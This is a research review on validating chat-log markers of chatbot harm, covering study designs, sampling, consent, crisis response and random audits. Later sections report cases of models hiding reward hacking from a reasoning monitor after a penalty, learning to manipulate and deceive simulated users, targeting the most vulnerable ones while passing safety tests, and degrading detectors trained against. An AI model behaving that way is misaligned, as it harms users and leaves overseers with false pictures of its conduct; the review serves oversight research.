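*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Vanderbilt study, calls for prospective studies that include chat logs. South London and Maudsley, a British mental-health trust, is similarly searching anonymised records for mentions of chatbots. The study that UCSF and Stanford are planning would also include the chats. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist on the team, told UCSF (2026) that it might find markers of an acute crisis, which companies could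 use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. A study of patients is suited to finding such markers, but their predictive value would be much lower among ordinary users.

Some patients agree to this kind of linkage. In *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions*, researchers in an American emergency department asked patients to share both their Facebook data and their medical records. A research assistant went through a written consent form with each patient, and a second screen listed the data before the download began. According to *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data*, a review, 1,008 of 1,432 social-media users in an emergency department agreed, or about 70%. The rate was lower in *Patients' willingness to share digital health and non-health data for research*, where researchers approached 595 emergency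 patients, of whom 206 took part and 104 agreed to share any digital data immediately.

### Starting from the harm

For rare harms, a case-control study is more efficient than a cohort study because it starts with people who came to harm and works backwards. Researchers might recruit people who have had a first psychotic episode, along with people of the same age and sex who use the same chatbot about as much but have had no episode. They would establish when each illness began, then collect that person's chats from a fixed period before it and the comparison group's chats from the same calendar period. If the marker appeared in the chats of 20% of the cases and 10% of the comparison group, 200 people in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cohort study would have to follow two million users for a year to observe 200 cases of an illness that affects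 one user in 10,000 a year.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* already has cases but lacks a comparison group. Journalists' reporting corroborated some of the events in the logs.

The main weakness of the design is that chats from just before the recorded date may reflect psychosis instead of contributing to it, because psychosis can develop for weeks before anyone notices. Researchers can exclude chats from the last few weeks, but only if they know the date. Just 86 of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* indicate when the harm began.

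Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, had the same trouble when they compared people's Google searches before a suicide attempt with their usual searches. Of the 99 people they approached, 62 agreed to an interview and 26 provided search data. The 62 reported 71 attempts, 44 of which they could date to within two weeks, and the team had searches for 30. Searches changed in the two months before 7 of those 30 attempts. But the team examined 21 search features over four time windows, so some of the changes may be coincidence.

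A study can mislead if it skips too short a period before the harm or collects data from too short a period. *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders* reports that 27 of 43 young people in hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour had made searches related to suicide. Fourteen of the 27 had made all of these searches at least four weeks before admission, so a study that collected only the last three weeks of data would have missed them.

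Comparing people with themselves, as Areán and colleagues did, avoids the need to find a similar comparison group. *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt* uses a version called the case-crossover design, comparing a patient's clinical notes from the 30 days before a first suicide attempt with notes from a control period in the same patient's life. Genes and sex can't explain a difference between the two periods, but a recent bereavement could. In a study of chat markers, a new model version released between the two periods could also explain a difference.

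### Randomizing the model version

Only random assignment can show whether changing the chatbot changes the harm. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, runs both at the same time for perhaps three months, and keeps each user on the assigned version. Researchers score the marker in both groups and measure harm the same way in each, including among people who stop using the chatbot. They then compare all users by the version they were assigned.

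This comparison would reveal a change in harm even if the marker were useless. Its main weakness is that it needs many users. Researchers could reduce that number by studying only people whose chats carried the marker in the month before the rollout. If 4% of them would come to harm with the old version and 3.6% with the new one, about 36,000 users per version would be enough. But such a study would miss harm to everyone else, including users who never trigger a flag but whom a curt chatbot discourages from seeking help. Researchers also must not select people by their flags during the rollout, because the version affects who gets flagged.

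Because a new model changes many things at once, Li and colleagues suggest varying a single response policy or memory setting where possible and keeping the rest similar, much as Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement with the user in their three-week study. The developer should also have no good reason to think one version is more dangerous than the other, since it would then knowingly expose half the users to harm.

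Each rollout provides only one data point for estimating trial-level surrogacy, so the developer has to repeat the procedure dozens of times with the same marker and outcome. A standing panel of consenting users, whom the developer randomizes again for each update, would make this easier. A hundred tests of lasting false beliefs would take 760,000 interviews, which 76,000 users could provide by giving ten each over several years.

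| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Use it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort with donated chats | Whether the marker comes before a decline, and how often | Donors differ from other users | Warning |
| Linkage to records | The same for recorded harms, even if people stop replying | Much harm is never recorded | Warning |
| Case-control | Which markers come before a rare harm | The illness may have begun before its recorded date | Finding candidate markers for warning |
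| One randomized rollout | Whether a new version changes harm | It needs very many users | Comparing those two versions |
| Repeated rollouts | Whether effects on the marker predict effects on harm | Cost, and updates that differ in kind | Comparing future versions |

To track a population, researchers need to measure the outcome in a fresh random sample of users every few months and check whether it rises and falls with the marker. None of the designs above is ideal for this.

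### Interviewing a few users to learn about all of them

An ordinary random sample for such a survey would contain very few flagged users. Two-phase sampling solves this by applying Pinterest's sampling method to people. Researchers score every user with the marker, measure the true outcome in a random subset that over-represents flagged users, and weight each interview by the number of users it represents. The figures below are invented.

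| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Users interviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users each interview represents | 10 | 990 |
| Interviewees with a lasting false belief | 100 | 20 |
| Estimated users with a lasting false belief | 1,000 | 19,800 |

The estimated total is 20,800 out of a million, or about 2.1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 6%. The same interviews show that the flag has a predictive value of 10% and a sensitivity of only about 5%.

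How many flagged users to include depends on what the marker is for. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 20 flagged users, far too few to estimate the predictive value. But it would measure the overall rate more precisely, with a standard error of 0.32 percentage points instead of 0.44, because most of the false beliefs here are among unflagged users. A team that wants to track a population should therefore stay closer to the natural mix. Including extra flagged users helps more when flagged users account for much of the harm. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of users were flagged and had half of the serious events, devoting about 7% of the checks to flagged users would give the same precision as a simple random sample 75% larger.

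Predictions about the people nobody interviewed can sharpen the estimate further. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, show how to use predictions without letting them replace the outcome. For a simple rate, with interviewees chosen at random, the basic idea is:

estimated rate = average prediction for all users + average of (true outcome − prediction) among interviewees

Suppose a model estimates, from each user's chats, the chance that the user has a lasting false belief. Its predictions average 3.0% across a million users. Among 2,000 randomly chosen interviewees, they average 3.1%, but only 2.1% of the interviewees have such a belief. The predictions are one percentage point too high on average, so the estimated share of all users with such a belief is 3.0% − 1.0%, or 2.0%. If the interviews over-represent flagged users, both interviewee figures need the same weights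 as before.

Poor predictions could still add noise, so Ji and colleagues use the interviews to learn how the predictions relate to the true outcome and how much to rely on them. With a large enough sample, their method does at least as well as using the interviews alone.

The gain depends on how much of the variation in the outcome the predictions explain. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with a distress score explain a quarter of its variation and save up to a quarter of the interviews. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, they save almost none. For example, the flag in the table explains only 0.3% of the variation in false beliefs, even though flagged users are five times as likely to have one.

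In a randomized rollout, researchers should make the correction separately for each version, in case the predictions are less accurate for one of them. The correction works only if the interviewees are a random subset. That assumption fails when people refuse interviews or when users delete their chats, which the model needs to make predictions.

### Fixing the rules before the outcomes arrive

Before they see any outcomes, researchers should register the marker's full definition: the judge model, its exact prompt, the threshold and the period of chats it covers. The delusion logs alone have 28 message types. Trying each with three thresholds and four time periods gives 336 possible markers, and about 17 of them would appear to predict harm at the 5% level even if none did. Researchers can still explore other definitions, but they should test any promising one on new people.

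The people who assess outcomes shouldn't see the chats, and the people who score the chats shouldn't know the outcomes. An interviewer who has read a user's delusional-sounding messages will probably rate that user as more deluded than one who hasn't. In the Vanderbilt study, the same raters read a clinician's note and decided both whether the patient had used a chatbot and whether that use had worsened the psychosis. This was a sensible way to find cases, but a study that tests a marker has to count every psychotic episode, whether or not anyone blames a chatbot for it.

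The timing of the survey and the chats should also suit the research question. Sehgal and colleagues repeated their analysis using only chats from the 14 days before the survey, to match the period the depression questionnaire covers. The gap in mental-health conversations remained (3.2% against 6.7%), but 128 of the 766 participants had no chats in that period. A short period suits a study of current symptoms. To show that chats *precede* a decline, researchers need to measure symptoms both before and after the chats.

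Deciding when to ask for the chats is harder. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked for consent to collect them only at the final interview, because people who know that someone will read their conversations may write differently. But by then, a participant who has had a bad month may refuse, so the outcome affects which chats the researchers get. Randomly assigning participants to be asked at the start or at the end would show how large each problem is.

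Researchers also need a plan for participants who stop replying. They can offer a random subset of these people a phone call and a larger payment, then weight the answers they get to represent the others who dropped out. Records of hospital admissions and deaths can fill some of the remaining gaps, if participants consented to that at the start.

Donated histories can also be incomplete. A user may have deleted the worst conversations, kept two accounts or discussed the same worry with several chatbots. Researchers can collect chats every month to capture some before users delete them, and use a short questionnaire to ask about deleted chats and other services. Use of several chatbots also makes the effect of a randomized rollout harder to detect. If half of each user's relevant conversations happen elsewhere, the measured effect may shrink by half, and the study would then need about four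 times as many users.

### Consent and crises

Chat histories may be among the most private things people give to researchers. In the research for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a script on the donor's computer removed names and email addresses before upload. This is a good precaution, but long histories may still identify someone after such details are gone, according to *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026). A person's illness, job and divorce can together be enough to identify them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 donated conversations from 1,252 people to study what chat logs reveal about health. Chat histories also describe people who never agreed to take part, such as the neighbour accused of spying.

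Donors may not understand what they are sharing. In a UK survey described in *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection*, about three quarters of people were willing to share internet data for medical research, but more than 40% wrongly thought the data would include the content of their emails. A consent form should show examples of what researchers will read and disclose any linking to other data. The follow-up form in the study of 767 donors didn't specifically mention linking new data to the donated histories.

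Some of the chats will show a person in danger. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) reports what a panel of 24 experts thought researchers owe participants at risk of suicide. The panel strongly agreed that studies shouldn't exclude people because their risk is high. It also agreed that staff should review incoming data at least every weekday and respond to signs of imminent risk within 24 hours, preferably within 12. It split evenly on whether researchers should ask the police for a welfare check.

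Studies vary even more in how they respond to signs of suicide risk. *SIMON*, which monitors suicidal thoughts, does not respond in real time, partly because experts have no agreed way to judge how much danger someone is in and partly because data arrive only when a phone has Wi-Fi. It gives participants crisis numbers instead. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, staff contacted participants within 15 minutes of a worrying answer and called the parents of those who didn't reply.

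How researchers should respond to a donated chat depends largely on its age. If someone wrote down a plan yesterday, researchers should phone them. If the plan is two years old, they should probably send a list of services and ask a gentle question. Researchers therefore need to screen the most recent chats as soon as they arrive, not when the analysis begins. Any help they give may prevent the outcome they are studying, but they should still give it, follow the same rules in every group, and record who received it.

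### Who can get the data?

Outside researchers can collect chats without the developer's help. ChatGPT has an export function, and European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect chat histories from 300 users. These methods are enough for a cohort, linkage or case-control study, but only the developer can randomly assign its users to model versions.

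European Union law will soon give researchers another way to get data. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online services. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in that category, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Search Engine Journal reports that the duties include giving vetted researchers access to data for work on systemic risks. Vermeulen, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, writes that these duties start to apply in January 2027. This access could help researchers track markers across a population. It is unclear how far it will extend to private conversations, and it wouldn't supply health outcomes.

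Money is another constraint. At $10 an interview, the 760,000 interviews for a hundred rollouts would cost $7.6 million, more than OpenAI's entire grant programme for research on how AI affects teenagers. That programme opened in September 2026 with $5 million and offers awards of up to $1 million, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026).

A developer could run those rollouts without seeing anyone's medical records. It would assign the versions, score the chats and send the scores under code numbers to an independent body, such as a university or a national statistics office. That body would interview the users or look up their records, with their consent, and return only totals for each version. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible and limiting how long anyone keeps it, which this arrangement would allow. The contract should also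 let the independent body publish the results even if the developer objects.

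## Does a valid marker stay valid once developers act on it?

Suppose a developer runs the hundred rollouts and finds that harm fell by a predictable amount whenever an update lowered a marker. This result applies to the models, users and training methods behind those updates. It may stop holding if the developer trains a model to avoid the marker, or if the model or its users change. If the developer has also stopped measuring harm because the marker seems good enough, nobody will notice that the marker no longer predicts it.

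### How a penalty can remove the phrase and leave the influence

Many chatbots learn partly from ratings. The model writes several replies to a message, people or a scoring model rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of reply more likely. A developer who wants fewer flags can lower the rating of every flagged reply.

The table shows three replies the chatbot might give to the user with the smart TV. All the numbers are invented.

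| Reply | Rating | Score with a 0.5 penalty for flags | Users who still hold the belief a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the neighbour is spying (flagged) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Asks what else the neighbour has done that seems suspicious | 0.7 | 0.7 | 27% |
| Explains why screens flicker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 15% |

At first, the model confirms the spying 60% of the time, asks the leading question 20% and explains the flicker 20%. With the penalty, confirmation has the lowest score of the three and the leading question has the highest, so training replaces confirmations with leading questions. After some training, the model confirms the spying 5% of the time, asks the leading question 75% and still explains the flicker 20%.

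Flags have fallen from 60% to 5%, but the share of users who keep the belief has fallen only from 26.4% to 24.8%. If explanations had replaced confirmations in the earlier rollouts, the developer would expect that share to fall by about 8 points, five times the actual drop. If training continued until the model always asked the leading question, there would be no flags, and 27% of users would keep the belief, slightly more than at the start.

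The same penalty would have worked if users had rated the explanation above the leading question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among a model's highest-scoring ones. Removing one kind of agreeable reply doesn't prevent this increase if another kind scores nearly as well, and Claude's users tended to approve of flagged conversations.

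The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes stock phrases of agreement, such as "you're right that", from a deeper sycophancy in which the model argues for the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. Simple penalties can fix the stock phrases, but to catch the deeper sycophancy, a detector has to identify what a reply omits.

### An accidental penalty at Google

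Google has measured this kind of substitution in a different setting. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

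Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by more than half. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, these mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

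This is only an analogy for chat markers. A model can take the same shortcut whether or not it writes about it, whereas the flagged words in a chat reach the user and may do some of the harm themselves. Someone who reads "CONFIRMED" will probably feel more certain than someone who reads a leading question, so removing the word should help at least a little. Google's figures also come from one small run that was not part of any production model, and we can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be in conversations. Google could check the solutions for shortcuts, but a chatbot developer who checks only conversations has no comparable way to discover that harm has continued.

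### Tests on sycophancy and simulated therapy

The closest test on companion-like chats used simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from other language models playing users. Some of these users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. When users in another setting were undecided about something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and they became much more likely to go ahead.

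Williams and colleagues then used LLM judges to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

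Harm could also be concentrated on very few users. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. A developer who checked conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of including none of these users. Real vulnerable users may be harder to spot, because the researchers gave the simulated ones background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

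Targeting the cause of sycophancy may work better than penalising its signs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied training data in which the preferred replies together taught sycophancy, although no single example did, so a filter that checks one reply at a time has nothing to remove. Methods that changed only the data or the training objective failed. The method that worked penalised the model when an internal signal of sycophancy influenced which reply it preferred. This reduced sycophancy in models of various sizes without damaging their general abilities.

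Fel and colleagues also checked whether detectors that read a model's internal activity still worked after training. In an experiment on shortcuts, one training method directly altered the model's internal activity to lower the detector's score. The model took fewer shortcuts, but the original detector became much less accurate, and the researchers had to refit it to the trained model. The original detector stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a grade.

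A developer should therefore report results from a separate detector, not the one it trained against, and have people label fresh conversations after each round of training. Even then, the developer would know only that the behaviour had become rarer, since neither study measured what happened to real people.

A team can also tune a system to a marker without training on it, by revising a safety prompt until the score is just good enough for release. In Schultzberg's support-agent example, a change exactly at the release cut-off has a 10% chance of failing to improve the outcome. The average for all released changes is 4.9%, because many pass by a wide margin. If the team stops revising as soon as each change passes, its releases bunch near the cut-off and their failure rate moves towards 10%.

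### When the model or its users change

Transport means applying a result from one population to another. Liu and colleagues describe a version in which a randomized trial has measured the marker and the outcome, but researchers know only the starting characteristics of the new population. The mix of people may differ between the two populations, but the intervention must affect the marker and the outcome in the same way among people with the same characteristics.

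Suppose an update lowers flags by five points for everyone. Each point of flags corresponds to 0.3 points of harm among socially isolated users and 0.02 points among others. The developer tests the update on a consumer chatbot, where 10% of users are isolated, then releases it in an office product, where 2% are.

| | Isolated users | Fall in flags | Fall in harm | Harm per point of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
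| Consumer chatbot | 10% | 5 points | 0.24 points | 0.048 |
| Office product | 2% | 5 points | 0.13 points | 0.026 |

A developer who applied the consumer ratio to the office product would claim nearly twice the real benefit. Weighting the two groups by their new shares fixes this only if the developer knows who is isolated and isolated office workers respond as isolated consumers do. Weighting can't help with groups the trial left out. A trial of adults, for instance, gives no direct evidence about 14-year-olds.

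A change to the model is harder to adjust for than a change in the mix of users. Dean and colleagues study a design much like the surrogate index. They train an AI model on untreated patients to predict a disease, apply it to heart recordings from before and after a treatment, and take the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect. A developer could similarly train a model on chats with an old version, apply it to users' conversations from before and after an update, and take the change in predicted risk as the update's effect.

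Researchers can check some of the conditions for this without seeing any outcomes after treatment. The training data must include recordings like the new ones, and the latest recording must contain all the useful information in the earlier ones. Researchers can test the second condition by checking whether adding an earlier recording improves the predictions. A single recent chat could easily lack useful information from earlier chats.

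Recordings alone can't confirm two other conditions. First, if neither group were treated, the same recording must imply the same risk in the training patients as in the patients who later get the treatment. Second, the treatment must work through something the recording shows.

Chats are especially likely to break this last condition because the chatbot writes half of each conversation. Suppose the old version told users it was worried about them only when they were in serious trouble. A model trained on those chats to predict hospital admissions would predict a higher risk whenever the chatbot said this. If an update made the chatbot say it more readily, predicted admissions would rise even though nobody was worse off. Scoring only the user's messages would reduce the problem but not remove it, because people write differently when the chatbot behaves differently.

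Dean and colleagues correct the predictions with a small number of real outcomes. For a chatbot, that means interviewing some users of the new version.

Even a simple test can measure different things in different models. A common test of sycophancy counts how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate combines how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer and an objection lowers that to 40%, so it switches. After further training, it starts at 90% and the same objection lowers its confidence to 70%, so it doesn't switch. The test score improves even though the objection moved the model just as far. The study finds that the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot changes firmness far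 more than it changes the effect of a user's claim.

### Random audits

Changes like these would matter less if developers kept measuring harm, but a marker is attractive mainly because it lets them stop measuring it. Under Schultzberg's release rule, the company in the support-agent example runs A/B tests only on changes that move the eval score by between −3.0 and +2.9 points, so all its new outcome data come from those changes. Schultzberg proves that these data are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the untested releases.

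In a simulation, the company considers 150 changes per period and releases about 19 of them without an A/B test. At some point, the largest gains on the eval stop bringing real improvements, as might happen if developers started to game it. The share of untested releases that fail to improve the outcome then rises from about 6% to 31%, or roughly six releases per period. A statistical monitor of the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs, which is lower than its false alarm rate before the problem began.

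Schultzberg's remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the releases that would otherwise go untested. The release goes ahead, but some users stay on the old version so that the company can compare outcomes. The table shows a schedule that audits 40% of releases, or about eight per period. In the example, untested releases improve the outcome by an average of 0.38 percentage points while the eval works, and by about 0.10 points after it breaks down.

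| Periods since the breakdown | Releases audited | Average gain to expect if the eval still works (95% range) | Likely average gain in the audits | Failed releases if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.11 to 0.65 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.19 to 0.57 | 0.10 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.23 to 0.54 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.25 to 0.52 | 0.10 | 24 |

The audit results may look like bad luck after one period, but by the third or fourth they are hard to attribute to chance. Schultzberg's detector is stricter than this comparison because it has to limit false alarms across many repeated checks. It caught the breakdown in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods, and the company then went back to testing every change. This cut failed releases after the breakdown from 59 to 23 per run.

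The company has to choose the audited releases at random, because the ones that worried someone wouldn't represent the rest. It should also audit some of the changes it rejects, since a marker can make a helpful version look useless.

For a chatbot, eight audits of lasting false beliefs would take about 61,000 interviews and cost roughly $610,000, using the earlier estimates of sample size and cost. Each audit would keep only a few thousand users on the old version, which matters if the developer has reason to think that version is worse. A developer could realistically audit only the more common harms.

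### Replies that are wrong in themselves

If a chatbot urges users to hurt themselves, its developer should remove such replies without waiting for a trial to show that they raise the rate of injury. The replies are wrong even if users ignore them, just as a counsellor who urged a client to self-harm would have done wrong even if the client ignored it. The DeepMind researchers took the same view of manipulation. The drug-use advice in Williams and colleagues' simulations is another clear case, although no real person received it.

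This is a good argument for acting on some markers, but it applies only to markers of the chatbot's own behaviour. A user who writes about suicide or chats at 3 a.m. has done nothing wrong, and making either behaviour rarer is worthwhile only if it helps the user. Agreement is a mixed case, because it is fine for the chatbot to agree with a user who is right. But telling a user that a neighbour is definitely spying on them is a fault whatever the user does next, because the chatbot can't know that from a flickering screen.

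The argument also doesn't remove the problem of training pressure. Encouraging self-harm is wrong in itself, and if a penalty teaches the chatbot to do it more subtly, the count falls while the chatbot is still encouraging self-harm. The developer still needs an accurate detector and people to recheck it.

Outcomes also matter when developers can remove a bad reply in several ways. A chatbot could stop encouraging self-harm by responding with care or by refusing to discuss the subject. Both would bring the marker to zero, but refusal might leave some users with nobody to talk to. A developer who cites a fall in bad replies to justify a riskier feature, such as a more intimate companion, is also making a claim about overall harm and needs evidence for it.

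Suppose an update cuts replies that encourage self-harm from 1,000 a day to 200, and people have confirmed that the detector is equally accurate on both versions. The developer can say that its chatbot now encourages self-harm 800 fewer times a day, but not how many injuries the update prevented, because some users would have ignored the encouragement and others may hurt themselves without it.

To estimate how much harm it has prevented, a developer needs outcomes from users of the model versions it is comparing, or audits recent enough to show that the ratio of harm to flags has not changed. If it has trained the model against the marker since its last audit, it should report only the fall in flagged replies.
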